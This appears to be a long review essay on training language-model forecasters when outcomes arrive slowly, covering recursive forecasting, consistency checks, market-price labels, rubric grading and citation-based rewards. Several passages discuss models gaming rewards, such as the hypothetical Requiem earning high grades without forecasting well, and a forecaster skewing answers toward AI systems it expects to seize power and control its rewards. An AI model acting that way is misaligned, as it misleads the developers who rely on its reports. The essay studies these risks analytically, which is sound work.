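The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested for a link between short-range accuracy and long-range judgement. Its 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and some of the questions extended to 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

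When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasters' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-run risks, so a good short-range record gave no indication of whether to believe the higher or lower estimates. Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, so this result does not show that short-range skill fails to transfer to long-range questions. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will allow a first comparison of short-range and medium-range accuracy.

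Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Many of the resolved questions were about figures that change slowly or rare events that did not happen, so the simple rules did well. A language model trained on similar questions could earn good rewards by learning those rules, and would then have little practice with the cases where they fail.

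### AI progress as a broken pattern

Forecasters can underestimate progress when its pace increases, as some did with AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) scored a range of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution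 to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

A short horizon did not prevent these mistakes. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that began to look wrong within two months. In January, the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. Cotra expected that task length to rise to 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

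Todd attributes his early errors partly to compromising between two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the new pace and the old one, but the faster pace continued. Such a compromise is reasonable when a recent change may be temporary, and it would score well on many short-range questions.

These failures are not fully independent, because faster AI progress affected nearly all the questions at once. Other forecasts predicted change that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid development that they helped write. They revised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The tournament's forecasters were also too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50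 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. A developer therefore cannot correct a long-range forecaster by simply telling it to expect faster change.

Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score can mislead about practical results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI handles inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

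### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text written up to 1930 could forecast the 1940s, and researchers could score the forecasts today. Such "vintage" models extend the gap between training cutoff and present from months to decades, so researchers could in principle run the transfer test at horizons of ten years or more.

Several families of these models exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of old Polish text, lists earlier ones:

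- TiMaGPT consists of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022.
- ChronoGPT has one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. Its makers wanted to keep later knowledge out of tests of financial forecasting.
- Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters and versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a 7-billion-parameter model in *A Language Model from 1913*. They also built a test of 2,344 historical events to check what a model knows and whether it has learned anything from after its cutoff. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on English text from before 1931. It was the largest model of this kind in April 2026.

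The results on forecasting are still preliminary. Levine and colleagues gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured surprise, meaning how little probability the model gave to the words. Surprise increased for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and a 2026 with steamships and railways.

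A model's surprise at a description of a later event is a poor substitute for a scored forecast, because it can reflect unfamiliar names and words as well as how unlikely the event was from the standpoint of 1930. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, found that surprise at events after 1840, measured against a modern model, also rose in models of old text that had no 1840 cutoff. It rose by 9% even in a model whose training collection included the work used for the test. A proper backtest would collect probabilities on definite questions and calculate Brier scores.

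Later information also gets into the training text through misdated documents or modern introductions and footnotes in old books. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although its makers filtered the text for anachronisms. Teaching the model to hold a conversation could let in more, because its makers used modern Claude models to judge its answers and produce practice conversations.

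Models trained on old text are also weak. Old books and newspapers exist only on paper, and scanning them introduces errors. In controlled tests, training on ordinary scans was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect over a trillion words and word fragments of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Halawi and colleagues needed GPT-4, a stronger model, to come near the human crowd, and they gave it current news.

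Better models would not fix the shortage of independent periods. Ten-year questions asked in 1930 all span the Depression and the start of the Second World War, so their outcomes are not independent. ChronoGPT's yearly cutoffs provide many starting points, but only two non-overlapping ten-year periods fit between 1999 and 2026. Researchers could train one copy of an old model on questions that resolve within a month and another on questions that take ten years, then compare them without waiting. This would estimate how well forecasting skill transferred in those decades, but a developer would have to assume that the same holds for a much stronger model forecasting from 2026.

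## Rewarding a forecast before the outcome is known

A developer who cannot wait a year to score a one-year forecast can base the reward on something available sooner. Researchers have proposed using the forecaster's own later forecast, the consistency of its answers to related questions, a market price, or a grade for its reasoning. All of these can miss errors that the outcome would reveal.

### A chain of forecasts

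Recursive forecasting, the remedy that Arun proposes for Requiem's fault, divides one long forecast into a chain of short ones. In the example, the model forecasts a November election from August, although its training can only use rewards that arrive within about a month:

1. On 7 August, the developer asks what the model will forecast on 7 September about its own 7 October forecast of the election.
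2. On 7 September, the developer asks what the model will forecast on 7 October. The gap between this answer and the August one determines the August reward.
3. On 7 October, the developer asks who will win, and uses the answer to score the September forecast.
4. On 7 November, the result scores the October forecast.

Suppose the model gives the eventual winner probabilities of 0.50 in August, 0.56 in September and 0.64 in October. If the penalty is the squared gap between each forecast and the next, with the last forecast compared to the outcome (1), the penalties are 0.06² = 0.0036 for August, 0.08² = 0.0064 for September and 0.36² = 0.1296 for October. The August score arrives after one month instead of three, but it measures how well the model predicted its own September forecast. Scored against the result, the August forecast would have received a penalty of 0.25.

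The argument that honest forecasting is the best strategy works backwards from the election. In October the model faces a proper scoring rule and a real outcome, so it does best to report its true probability. In September it has to predict the October forecast, X. If it reports p, its expected penalty is

E[(p − X)²] = (p − E[X])² + Var(X),

which is lowest when p equals the expected October forecast. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of doing well in a debate before October. The October forecast will be 0.70 if the debate goes well and 0.45 if it does not. The best September report is then 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60. This is also the candidate's true chance of winning as seen from September, provided that the October forecasts are honest. The same reasoning applies to August.

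A model might still try to gain by predicting a mistake it will make later. Arun replies that the later model has an incentive to avoid the mistake, though this assumes that the later model can also recognise it. The developer would explain the whole argument to the model.

The proposal is meant for a model that can already make good long-range forecasts but only tries to earn rewards that arrive soon. It would not help if Requiem's real aim were to please its users. Arun reports no experiments, so the case for the method is theoretical.

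### When the chain can be trusted

Arun's most important condition is a reliable outcome at the end. Without one, the model could give any forecasts as long as they agreed with each other. The condition may not hold for some questions, such as whether AI systems will seize power. The forecaster may expect those systems to control its rewards afterwards, and give the answer they would prefer. Arun suggests using the method mainly for events that should resolve well before any such takeover, or for early warning signs of one.

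The outcome measure can also be flawed. Suppose the developer asks which auditing method will best detect misaligned AI models, and measures success on test models that researchers have deliberately misaligned. The forecaster is then rewarded for naming a method that works on the test models, even if it would miss real cases.

The forecast should also have little effect on the outcome. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a shared forecaster whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this and speeds up, so the forecast comes true largely because the companies believed it. Any forecaster can have this problem, but it is harder to manage if the forecaster is an AI system that also acts in the world between forecasts.

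The model must believe that the developer will calculate the rewards. If it thinks the question is only a test, it may write whatever would look good if graded immediately. Arun recommends that developers build a record of keeping their promises to models. The remaining condition is that nobody trains another system against the forecasts, but the reward loop does this.

### How a small bias grows

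A preference for optimistic forecasts can grow along the chain. Suppose the model wants a high reward but also places a small value, b, on each unit of probability it reports. If it expects the next forecast to be m, it chooses p to maximize

−(p − m)² + bp,

and the best choice is p = m + b/2. With b = 0.04, the model adds 0.02 at every link. Over twelve monthly links the additions come to 0.24, so an event with a true chance of 0.50 gets a first forecast of 0.74. A single direct forecast would have been only 0.02 too high. According to Arun, this kind of bias grows linearly with the Brier score and exponentially with the log score. A simple lack of knowledge about elections should enter only once, however long the chain is.

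Training can correct the bias because each forecast is, on average, 0.02 higher than the next one. But if forecasts typically move by 0.10 from month to month, reliably detecting so small a gap takes about (2.80 × 0.10/0.02)² = 196 independent chains.

### Learning a guess from a guess

Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that Richard Sutton set out in 1988. *Temporal-Difference Networks* (2015) describes its essential idea as "learning a guess from a guess". The update rule is

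V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the estimate in the present situation, and V(s′) is the estimate in the next one. r is any reward received in between, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. The election example has no reward before the result and no discount, so r is 0 and γ is 1. The rule then moves each forecast part of the way towards the next one, and the last forecast towards the result.

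The two methods differ mainly in purpose. Temporal-difference learning trains a predictor to become more accurate. Arun wants to draw out an ability the model already has, and hopes the chain will work fairly well even before training.

A small example shows how slowly outcomes travel back through a chain. Suppose there are three forecast dates, every estimate starts at 0.5, and α is 0.5. Each run follows one event from the first date to the outcome, and the event happens every time. In the simplest version of the method, each estimate is corrected once per run, as soon as the next date arrives:

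| | First date | Second date | Third date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After run 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| After run 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| After run 3 | 0.5625 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |

In the first run, the first two estimates each match the next one, so neither changes. Only the third estimate is scored against the real outcome. The second estimate starts to improve in the second run, and the first estimate in the third run. Scoring the first estimate directly against the outcome would have moved it to 0.75 at the end of the first run.

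The first estimate received feedback promptly in the first two runs, but that feedback contained no information about what had happened. With twelve monthly links, the feedback on the one-year forecast would not reflect the outcome until the twelfth run.

Overlapping runs help, but they do not remove the wait. Suppose the developer follows many bakeries, with some at every stage of their year. The developer can train the one-month forecasts on real accounts after one month, the two-month forecasts on the improved one-month forecasts a month later, and so on. Information from the accounts first reaches the one-year forecasts after twelve months, which is how long direct scoring would have taken. A developer with old records could replay them from the end backwards without waiting, but those records would also allow direct scoring.

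The table leaves out the news that a real forecaster would also read between dates. If a rival bakery closes in the first month and the forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.58, the first forecast gets a useful correction eleven months before the accounts arrive. Early corrections like this are how the chain saves time, and they depend on the forecaster already knowing what such news means for the year's profit. If its forecasts for second shops are 0.15 too high at every date, comparing one month's forecast with the next will not reveal the error.

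Evidence on how well models use additional news is mixed. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, forecasts generally improved between the first and last summaries that a model wrote while researching a question. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested small models on news that appeared between two forecast dates. Giving them every update in order did not consistently improve their forecasts compared with giving them only the latest one. The models tended to treat minor news as significant and to change their forecasts even when the reference forecasters had not changed theirs. If a later forecast overreacts in this way, using it to reward an earlier forecast adds noise to the reward.

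### Checking forecasts against each other

A developer can find some errors in forecasts before the outcome is known. If a model gives a 50% chance that a bakery's profit will rise and a 60% chance that it will not, the two forecasts cannot both be right, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this rule and nine others into tests. Another of the rules covers conditional forecasts. If a bakery has an 80% chance of getting a loan, and a 50% chance of higher profit if it gets one, the chance that it gets the loan and earns a higher profit must be 40%.

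One of their measures of inconsistency is the profit that a bettor could make for certain by betting against the forecasts. For an event with probability p whose opposite gets probability n, it is

−2 log(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1, and the measure gives 0.010. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but the measure gives 0.057 because it is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

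The researchers tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using eight language models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models answered 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 generated from news, all of which resolved by late August 2024. The table shows the correlation between the models' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A correlation of 1 means that error rises exactly in line with inconsistency, and a correlation of 0 means that the two are unrelated.

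| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional forecasts, two steps | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. All ten checks together predicted it only slightly better than a general knowledge test did, though a second measure of inconsistency gave higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues accept that consistency and accuracy are linked partly because better models tend to do well on everything. They suggest that the link may extend to longer horizons, but their questions resolved within months.

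A correlation among existing models also does not show that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. A model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. The researchers tried to improve GPT-4o-mini by asking it related questions and replacing its answers with the nearest consistent ones, so forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite would become about 45% and 55%. The model became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve on the other checks or in accuracy. The researchers warn that a model could learn to satisfy consistency rewards without forecasting better, and suggest having an adversary choose the checks the model is most likely to fail.

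Asking related questions can still help when a model makes a forecast. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* attributes one bot's win in a Metaculus tournament partly to this. For example, to forecast whether the economy would first shrink in the autumn, the bot would also ask about the summer and winter.

Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster 8B on outcomes, then applied the ten checks to its forecasts on questions that resolve as late as 2028. In their detailed results, training reduced inconsistency by 15% on the betting measure and 4% on the other, though the paper's main text gives 44% and 19%. But inconsistency between an event and its opposite rose by 46% on the betting measure and 37% on the other. The two conditional checks, which were the best guides to accuracy in the earlier study, improved by 15% and 3% on the betting measure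 and hardly changed on the other. These results are weak evidence that the model's long-range forecasts became more accurate.

### Using market prices as labels

A market price can replace the outcome as the target for a forecast. The price is available immediately, and because it is a probability, it is much less noisy than a single 0 or 1. Suppose an event's true chance is 0.60 and the market price is 0.65. The price's squared error relative to the true chance is 0.05² = 0.0025, while a single outcome's expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging about 96 independent outcomes with the same chance would reduce the expected squared error to that of the price.

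Levy tested the value of such labels with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model earned rewards for getting close to the correct answer. For a second copy, a weighted coin flip replaced each correct answer with 0 or 100, so an answer of 60 became 100 in 60% of cases. A third copy earned rewards only for using the right format. After 512 problems, the first copy answered about 75% correctly and the third about 67.5%. The second averaged about 65%, so learning from single outcomes was no better than learning with no information about the answers. Levy later added that these experiments used standard GRPO, which includes the division that distorts forecasts. This weakens the evidence against training on outcomes.

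Noise in outcomes averages out over many questions, but a market's systematic errors do not. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Prices may be biased because few people are trading or because traders copy each other. If prices overrate a certain kind of event by five percentage points, a forecaster trained on them will learn to do the same, and it will still score very well when measured against the market.

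*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* also considers using a later market price as the label. That price reflects news that has arrived since the forecast, so scoring a one-year forecast against the price a month later could reward the forecaster for anticipating that month's news. But if today's price already reflects all public information, it is also the best prediction of next month's price, and a forecaster that can look it up would learn mostly to copy it.

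Forecasters trained on prices may also do poorly where no market exists. Levy found that training on heavily traded markets quickly improved forecasts on similar questions but transferred poorly to other types, and went on to train larger models on real outcomes. Levy suggests that the market training had these effects because people write a lot about popular markets, so the model learns to find a good forecast online instead of reasoning for itself. This habit would not help the adviser, because nobody has published forecasts about a particular bakery's second shop.

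### Grading the reasoning

The remaining substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model uses to grade how the forecaster reached its answer. The grade is available immediately, however far away the outcome is. It can also show that a particular search was good or an inference was faulty, which a single outcome cannot. The grader is not given the outcome, so it cannot reward reasoning for rationalizing what happened, a risk that Xu and colleagues see in outcome rewards.

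*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes the most detailed test. The forecaster, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, researches a question in stages. After each stage, it writes a summary of its evidence, its current probability and what it still needs to find out, then clears everything else from its working memory before continuing. Another model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage on the searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the accuracy of the summary.

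Each subject has three criteria, each worth up to two points. A stage that scores 5, 4, 4, 3 and 6 out of 6 on the five subjects would earn a reward of 22/30, or 0.73. Serious faults, such as inventing a fact or using leaked outcomes, set the reward to −1. The grader also penalizes changes in probability that the evidence does not support.

The researchers tested the forecaster on 126 Polymarket questions and 229 from ForecastBench. PPO, an alternative to GRPO, compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of the group's average.

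| Version of the model | Brier score, Polymarket | Brier score, ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no summaries | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| With summaries, untrained | 0.193 | not tested |
| Trained on examples of research with summaries | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| Then trained with the rubric, GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Then trained with the rubric, PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Market price | 0.134 | not reported |

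Most of the improvement on Polymarket came before the rubric was used. The rubric then improved the score by 0.015 with PPO and 0.002 with GRPO. Both gains are smaller than the difference of about 0.037 that 126 questions are enough to detect reliably, under the assumptions used earlier for comparing forecasters. The PPO gain of 0.041 on ForecastBench is more convincing, since 229 questions are enough to detect a difference of about 0.028.

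The benefit also depended on the set-up. When the model worked without summaries and received one grade for its whole answer, rubric training with PPO left the ForecastBench score almost unchanged, at 0.197, and made the Polymarket forecasts worse. GRPO helped in the same set-up, lowering the ForecastBench score to 0.179.

A rubric can miss errors that look like good reasoning and penalize faults that do not affect accuracy. The researchers examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. They conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. The same result could mean that avoiding these errors does little to improve accuracy, and 30 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right. Han and colleagues make a related objection to Echo, a forecasting system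 from the company UniPat AI that also uses rubric rewards. They argue that its training signal differs from the real aim of predicting what happens.

The paper includes a proof that grading each stage gives the same average adjustment as scoring the final forecast, but with less noise. The proof assumes that the grades are calibrated, meaning that they match, on average, the final reward the work would earn. Checking that assumption for a one-year forecast requires outcomes from a year later. If the assumption is wrong, the forecaster may learn to get high grades without forecasting well, as Requiem did.

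## Systems already trained or ranked by predicted outcomes

Researchers have used predicted outcomes to train or guide systems that propose research ideas, recommend podcasts and carry out multi-step computer tasks. They checked the gains against real outcomes only in the podcast and computer-task experiments, where those outcomes arrived within about two months.

### From a forecast to a reward

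For the bakery adviser, the procedure would have five steps:

1. The developer chooses an outcome that someone will eventually measure, such as whether the bakery's profit rises over the next twelve months.
2. The developer phrases it as a question about each candidate action, for example "If the owner opens a second shop in March, will profit rise over the next twelve months?" Only the action changes from one question to the next.
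3. The adviser writes several recommendations for the same client. The forecaster answers the question for each one, using the same background information.
4. The training procedure turns the answers into rewards and adjusts the adviser.
5. Some owners follow the trained adviser and others follow the untrained one. A year later, the developer compares their accounts.

Training works without the fifth step, but no other step shows whether the advice has improved.

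In the third step, the forecaster can compare recommendations two at a time instead of giving probabilities. The reward is then the share of comparisons that a recommendation wins. With four recommendations there are six comparisons, and one that beats two of its three rivals earns 0.67. A recession that would hurt the bakery under every recommendation does not affect the ranking. But a narrow win counts as much as a large one, and the average reward can never rise. Among G candidates there are G(G − 1)/2 comparisons with one winner each, and every candidate takes part in G − 1 of them, so the average win rate is

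[G(G − 1)/2] ÷ [G(G − 1)] = 1/2.

The rewards during training therefore cannot show whether the adviser is getting better.

### Scientific Judge and Scientific Thinker

The fullest attempt to follow this procedure used citation counts as the slow outcome. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers would be cited more. They then used Scientific Judge to reward a second model, Scientific Thinker, for proposing research ideas.

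The researchers trained the judge on papers published through 2024 on the preprint server arXiv. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and kept a pair if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. The judge reads both papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

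In the tests, the judge saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and had to be right both times. Guessing would score 25%. The table gives the percentage of pairs that models with 4 and 30 billion parameters judged correctly.

| Test pairs | 4B untrained | 4B trained | 30B untrained | 30B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, same period as training | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
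| Papers from 2025 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 68.6 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 81.4 |
| Review scores at a machine learning conference | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Biology preprints | 53.1 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 70.6 |

The 2025 papers are the best test of whether training on old outcomes helps a model predict new ones. The researchers counted citations on 22 July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication. The original models came out in July and August 2025, so their training data could not have included the papers from September onwards. On the 194 pairs of those later papers, training on old outcomes still added about 12 percentage points for both model sizes. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can learn to predict outcomes most of a year ahead without waiting that long for new outcomes to train on.

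However, the test pairs had clear winners. In the 2025 set, the more-cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other. Ideas that one model proposes for the same prompt are likely to be closer in quality and harder to rank. The judge also learned from the abstracts of finished papers, which usually describe results, whereas the abstract of a proposed idea describes work that nobody has done.

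Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up project. It was trained on 4,000 papers from January to July. For each paper it wrote eight ideas, and the 4B judge compared all 28 pairs as if both ideas were published at the same time. An idea that won five of its seven comparisons earned a reward of 0.71.

To measure the improvement, the researchers had the trained and untrained generators each propose an idea for the same papers. Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then voted on which idea would be cited more. The 30B generator beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, and a 4B generator beat its own untrained version in 76.5%. In a control experiment, the researchers trained the generators using the original 4B model, not yet trained on the citation pairs, as the judge. The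 table shows how often the 30B generator beat its untrained version.

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Papers from January to July 2025 | Papers from August to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Not trained on citations | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A generator that had not improved would win about half the time. With the untrained judge, the generator won 73.0% of comparisons on the earlier papers, so about three quarters of the gain there did not depend on citation training. On the later papers, the share was about three fifths. Citation training seems to have helped, but each figure comes from 200 comparisons, and the 8.5-point difference on the earlier papers is only about twice its standard error.

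The votes are also weak evidence that the ideas are better. The voting models received the same prompt as the judge, asking which paper would have more citations. Their majority vote was right for 84.4% of pairs of published papers, but its accuracy is unknown for ideas that exist only as abstracts. If the judge and the voting models all overrate ambitious-sounding proposals, the generator can win both rewards and votes by writing them. The trained 30B generator won 54.2% of comparisons with ideas from the three voting models, up from 30.3% before training, but those same models cast the votes.

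Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. Doing so would take months of research and then another wait for citations. They also note that some papers with high potential receive few citations at first.

### Predicting which experiment will work

Experimental results arrive sooner than citations and are a more direct measure of whether an idea works. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model to predict which of two AI methods would do better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods and their results from conference papers, and gave it a search tool limited to papers from before June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than the cutoff. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 77%. On 45 pairs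 from research on language models, the system predicted 29 correctly, while the majority vote of five specialists predicted 22 correctly.

A smaller test used 35 unpublished ideas, about half of them generated by an AI system. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with an existing method and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The prediction system picked the winner in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but inconclusive. Wen and colleagues suggest using the system to reward an idea generator or to choose which ideas to try first, but they did not train a generator with it.

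For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public rankings of results on single benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on most of the pairs correctly predicted which method did better in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The trained model was right about 71% of the time when the two results were fairly close and about 85% of the time when they were further apart. A reward model has to make many close comparisons, so its overall test accuracy may overstate how well it can guide training.

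The test pairs came from the same years as the training pairs, so the original model's training text may already have covered some of the results. On 705 pairs from other fields, with results from 2024 or later, the trained models that answered in the same direct way and those given further reinforcement learning scored between 41% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. Guessing would score about 25%, because the models again had to be right in both orders. The version that did best on these pairs often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues also propose using their model as a reward for AI research agents, but acknowledge they have not measured how much it would help in generating ideas.

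Researchers could test Scientific Thinker properly by carrying out ideas from the trained and untrained generators and comparing the results. If the trained generator's ideas really won 81.5% of the time, about 18 pairs would give an 80% chance of showing that it wins more than half the time. If they won 60% of the time, the same test would need about 194 pairs. At 103 hours per idea, carrying out both ideas in each pair would take roughly 3,700 hours in the first case and 40,000 in the second.

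### Learning from the first days of a real outcome

Some slow outcomes can be partly observed before they are complete. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) used such partial results to find new podcasts that Spotify's listeners would keep returning to. They measured success by the number of days a listener returned to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it, so waiting for the full count would leave every new show without a score for two months.

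Their model, which is statistical and not a language model, first learns from older shows how activity in the early days relates to activity later. For a new show, it starts from the older shows' average and corrects it as listeners return or stay away. With a single early measurement, the corrected estimate of a show's total is

average past total + [c / (s + v/M)] × (early activity − average past early activity).

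Here c is the covariance, across past shows, between early activity and the total. It is larger when early activity is a good guide to the total. Early activity has variance s between shows and v between listeners of the same show, and M is the number of listeners observed so far. The full method applies the same correction to every day's activity at once.

Suppose past shows averaged 1.2 return days in the first ten days and 3.4 in total, and a new show averages 1.5 in its first ten days. With c = 0.27, s = 0.09 and v = 4, the estimated total is 3.6 days if the 1.5 comes from 10 listeners and 4.3 if it comes from 1,000. With few listeners, the estimate stays close to the past average of 3.4 because the good start could be luck.

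In Spotify's data, eight days of activity could explain half of the variation in shows' final averages, and a month could explain 95%, given enough listeners. The researchers then simulated 180 days of recommendations using real listening records. Their system soon did much better than one that waited for complete records. A third system used only data on whether listeners came back the next day. It kept up for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on the wrong shows.

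*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, reports a live test. Spotify randomly assigned users to a ranking that learned only from complete 60-day records or to one that also learned from partial records. For recently released shows, the ranking that used partial records increased listening time over the following 60 days by more than 50% per recommendation shown. Across all shows, the increase was more than 10%, although slightly fewer recommendations led to a first listen. Both increases were measured from actual listening over the full 60 days, so they do not depend on the model's predictions being right. Spotify later introduced the method for all users.

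The method still depended on slow outcomes from the past. The early data were useful only because the model had already learned from older shows how a show's first days related to its full two months. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the model had learned with an uninformative starting assumption, and it then did about as poorly as the system that waited for complete records.

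A bakery adviser could use early sales figures in the same way, but only for recommendations that an owner had followed. The figures could not help the adviser choose between four recommendations that a bakery had not tried. Early sales could also be misleading, because a second shop may lose money for its first six months and then become profitable. The model would need many completed examples to learn this.

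### Rewarding a rise in the chance of success

Predicted success can also help when an AI agent takes many steps before it learns whether it has completed a task. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, trained agents on tasks such as shopping on a website and doing household chores in a text game. Reinforcement learning for such agents often uses a critic, a model that estimates during the task how much reward is still to come. To test how well an ordinary critic could tell good actions from bad ones, the researchers first sampled several actions from the same point in a task, then continued the task several times from each action to see the results. The critic ranked actions less accurately the further they were from the end of the task, and its accuracy on the earliest steps was close to chance.

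Their method, SCALE, adds a second prediction to the critic: the probability that the agent will complete the task. An action earns credit when this probability rises and loses credit when it falls. Later changes also count, with decreasing weight:

credit = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

Here δ₀ is the change in predicted success after the action, δ₁ is the change after the next action, and λ is between 0 and 1. After the last action, the actual outcome, 1 or 0, is used instead of a prediction. Suppose the predicted chance of success goes from 0.40 to 0.55 to 0.50, and the agent then succeeds. The changes are +0.15, −0.05 and +0.50. With λ = 0.5, the first action's credit is 0.15 − 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.25. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and the credit is the outcome minus the initial prediction, 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

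SCALE also reduces the weight of this credit when the predictions are unreliable. The weight is the product of two factors. The first measures how much the critic's Brier score improves on the score it would get by always predicting the average success rate. If half the attempts succeed, that baseline is 0.25, so a critic with a Brier score of 0.15 has 40% less error and the factor is 0.4. The second factor measures how much of the variation in outcomes the predictions explain. If that is also 0.4, the credit gets a weight of 0.16. If the critic is no better than the baseline, the weight is zero and training relies on the ordinary estimates of reward.

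The agents' success rates were up to 4.1 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. The comparison below shows how much the weighting contributed with an 8-billion-parameter model. The scores are average success rates (%) on two tool-use benchmarks.

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for predicted success | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| Credit without the reliability weight | 48.00 | 45.83 |
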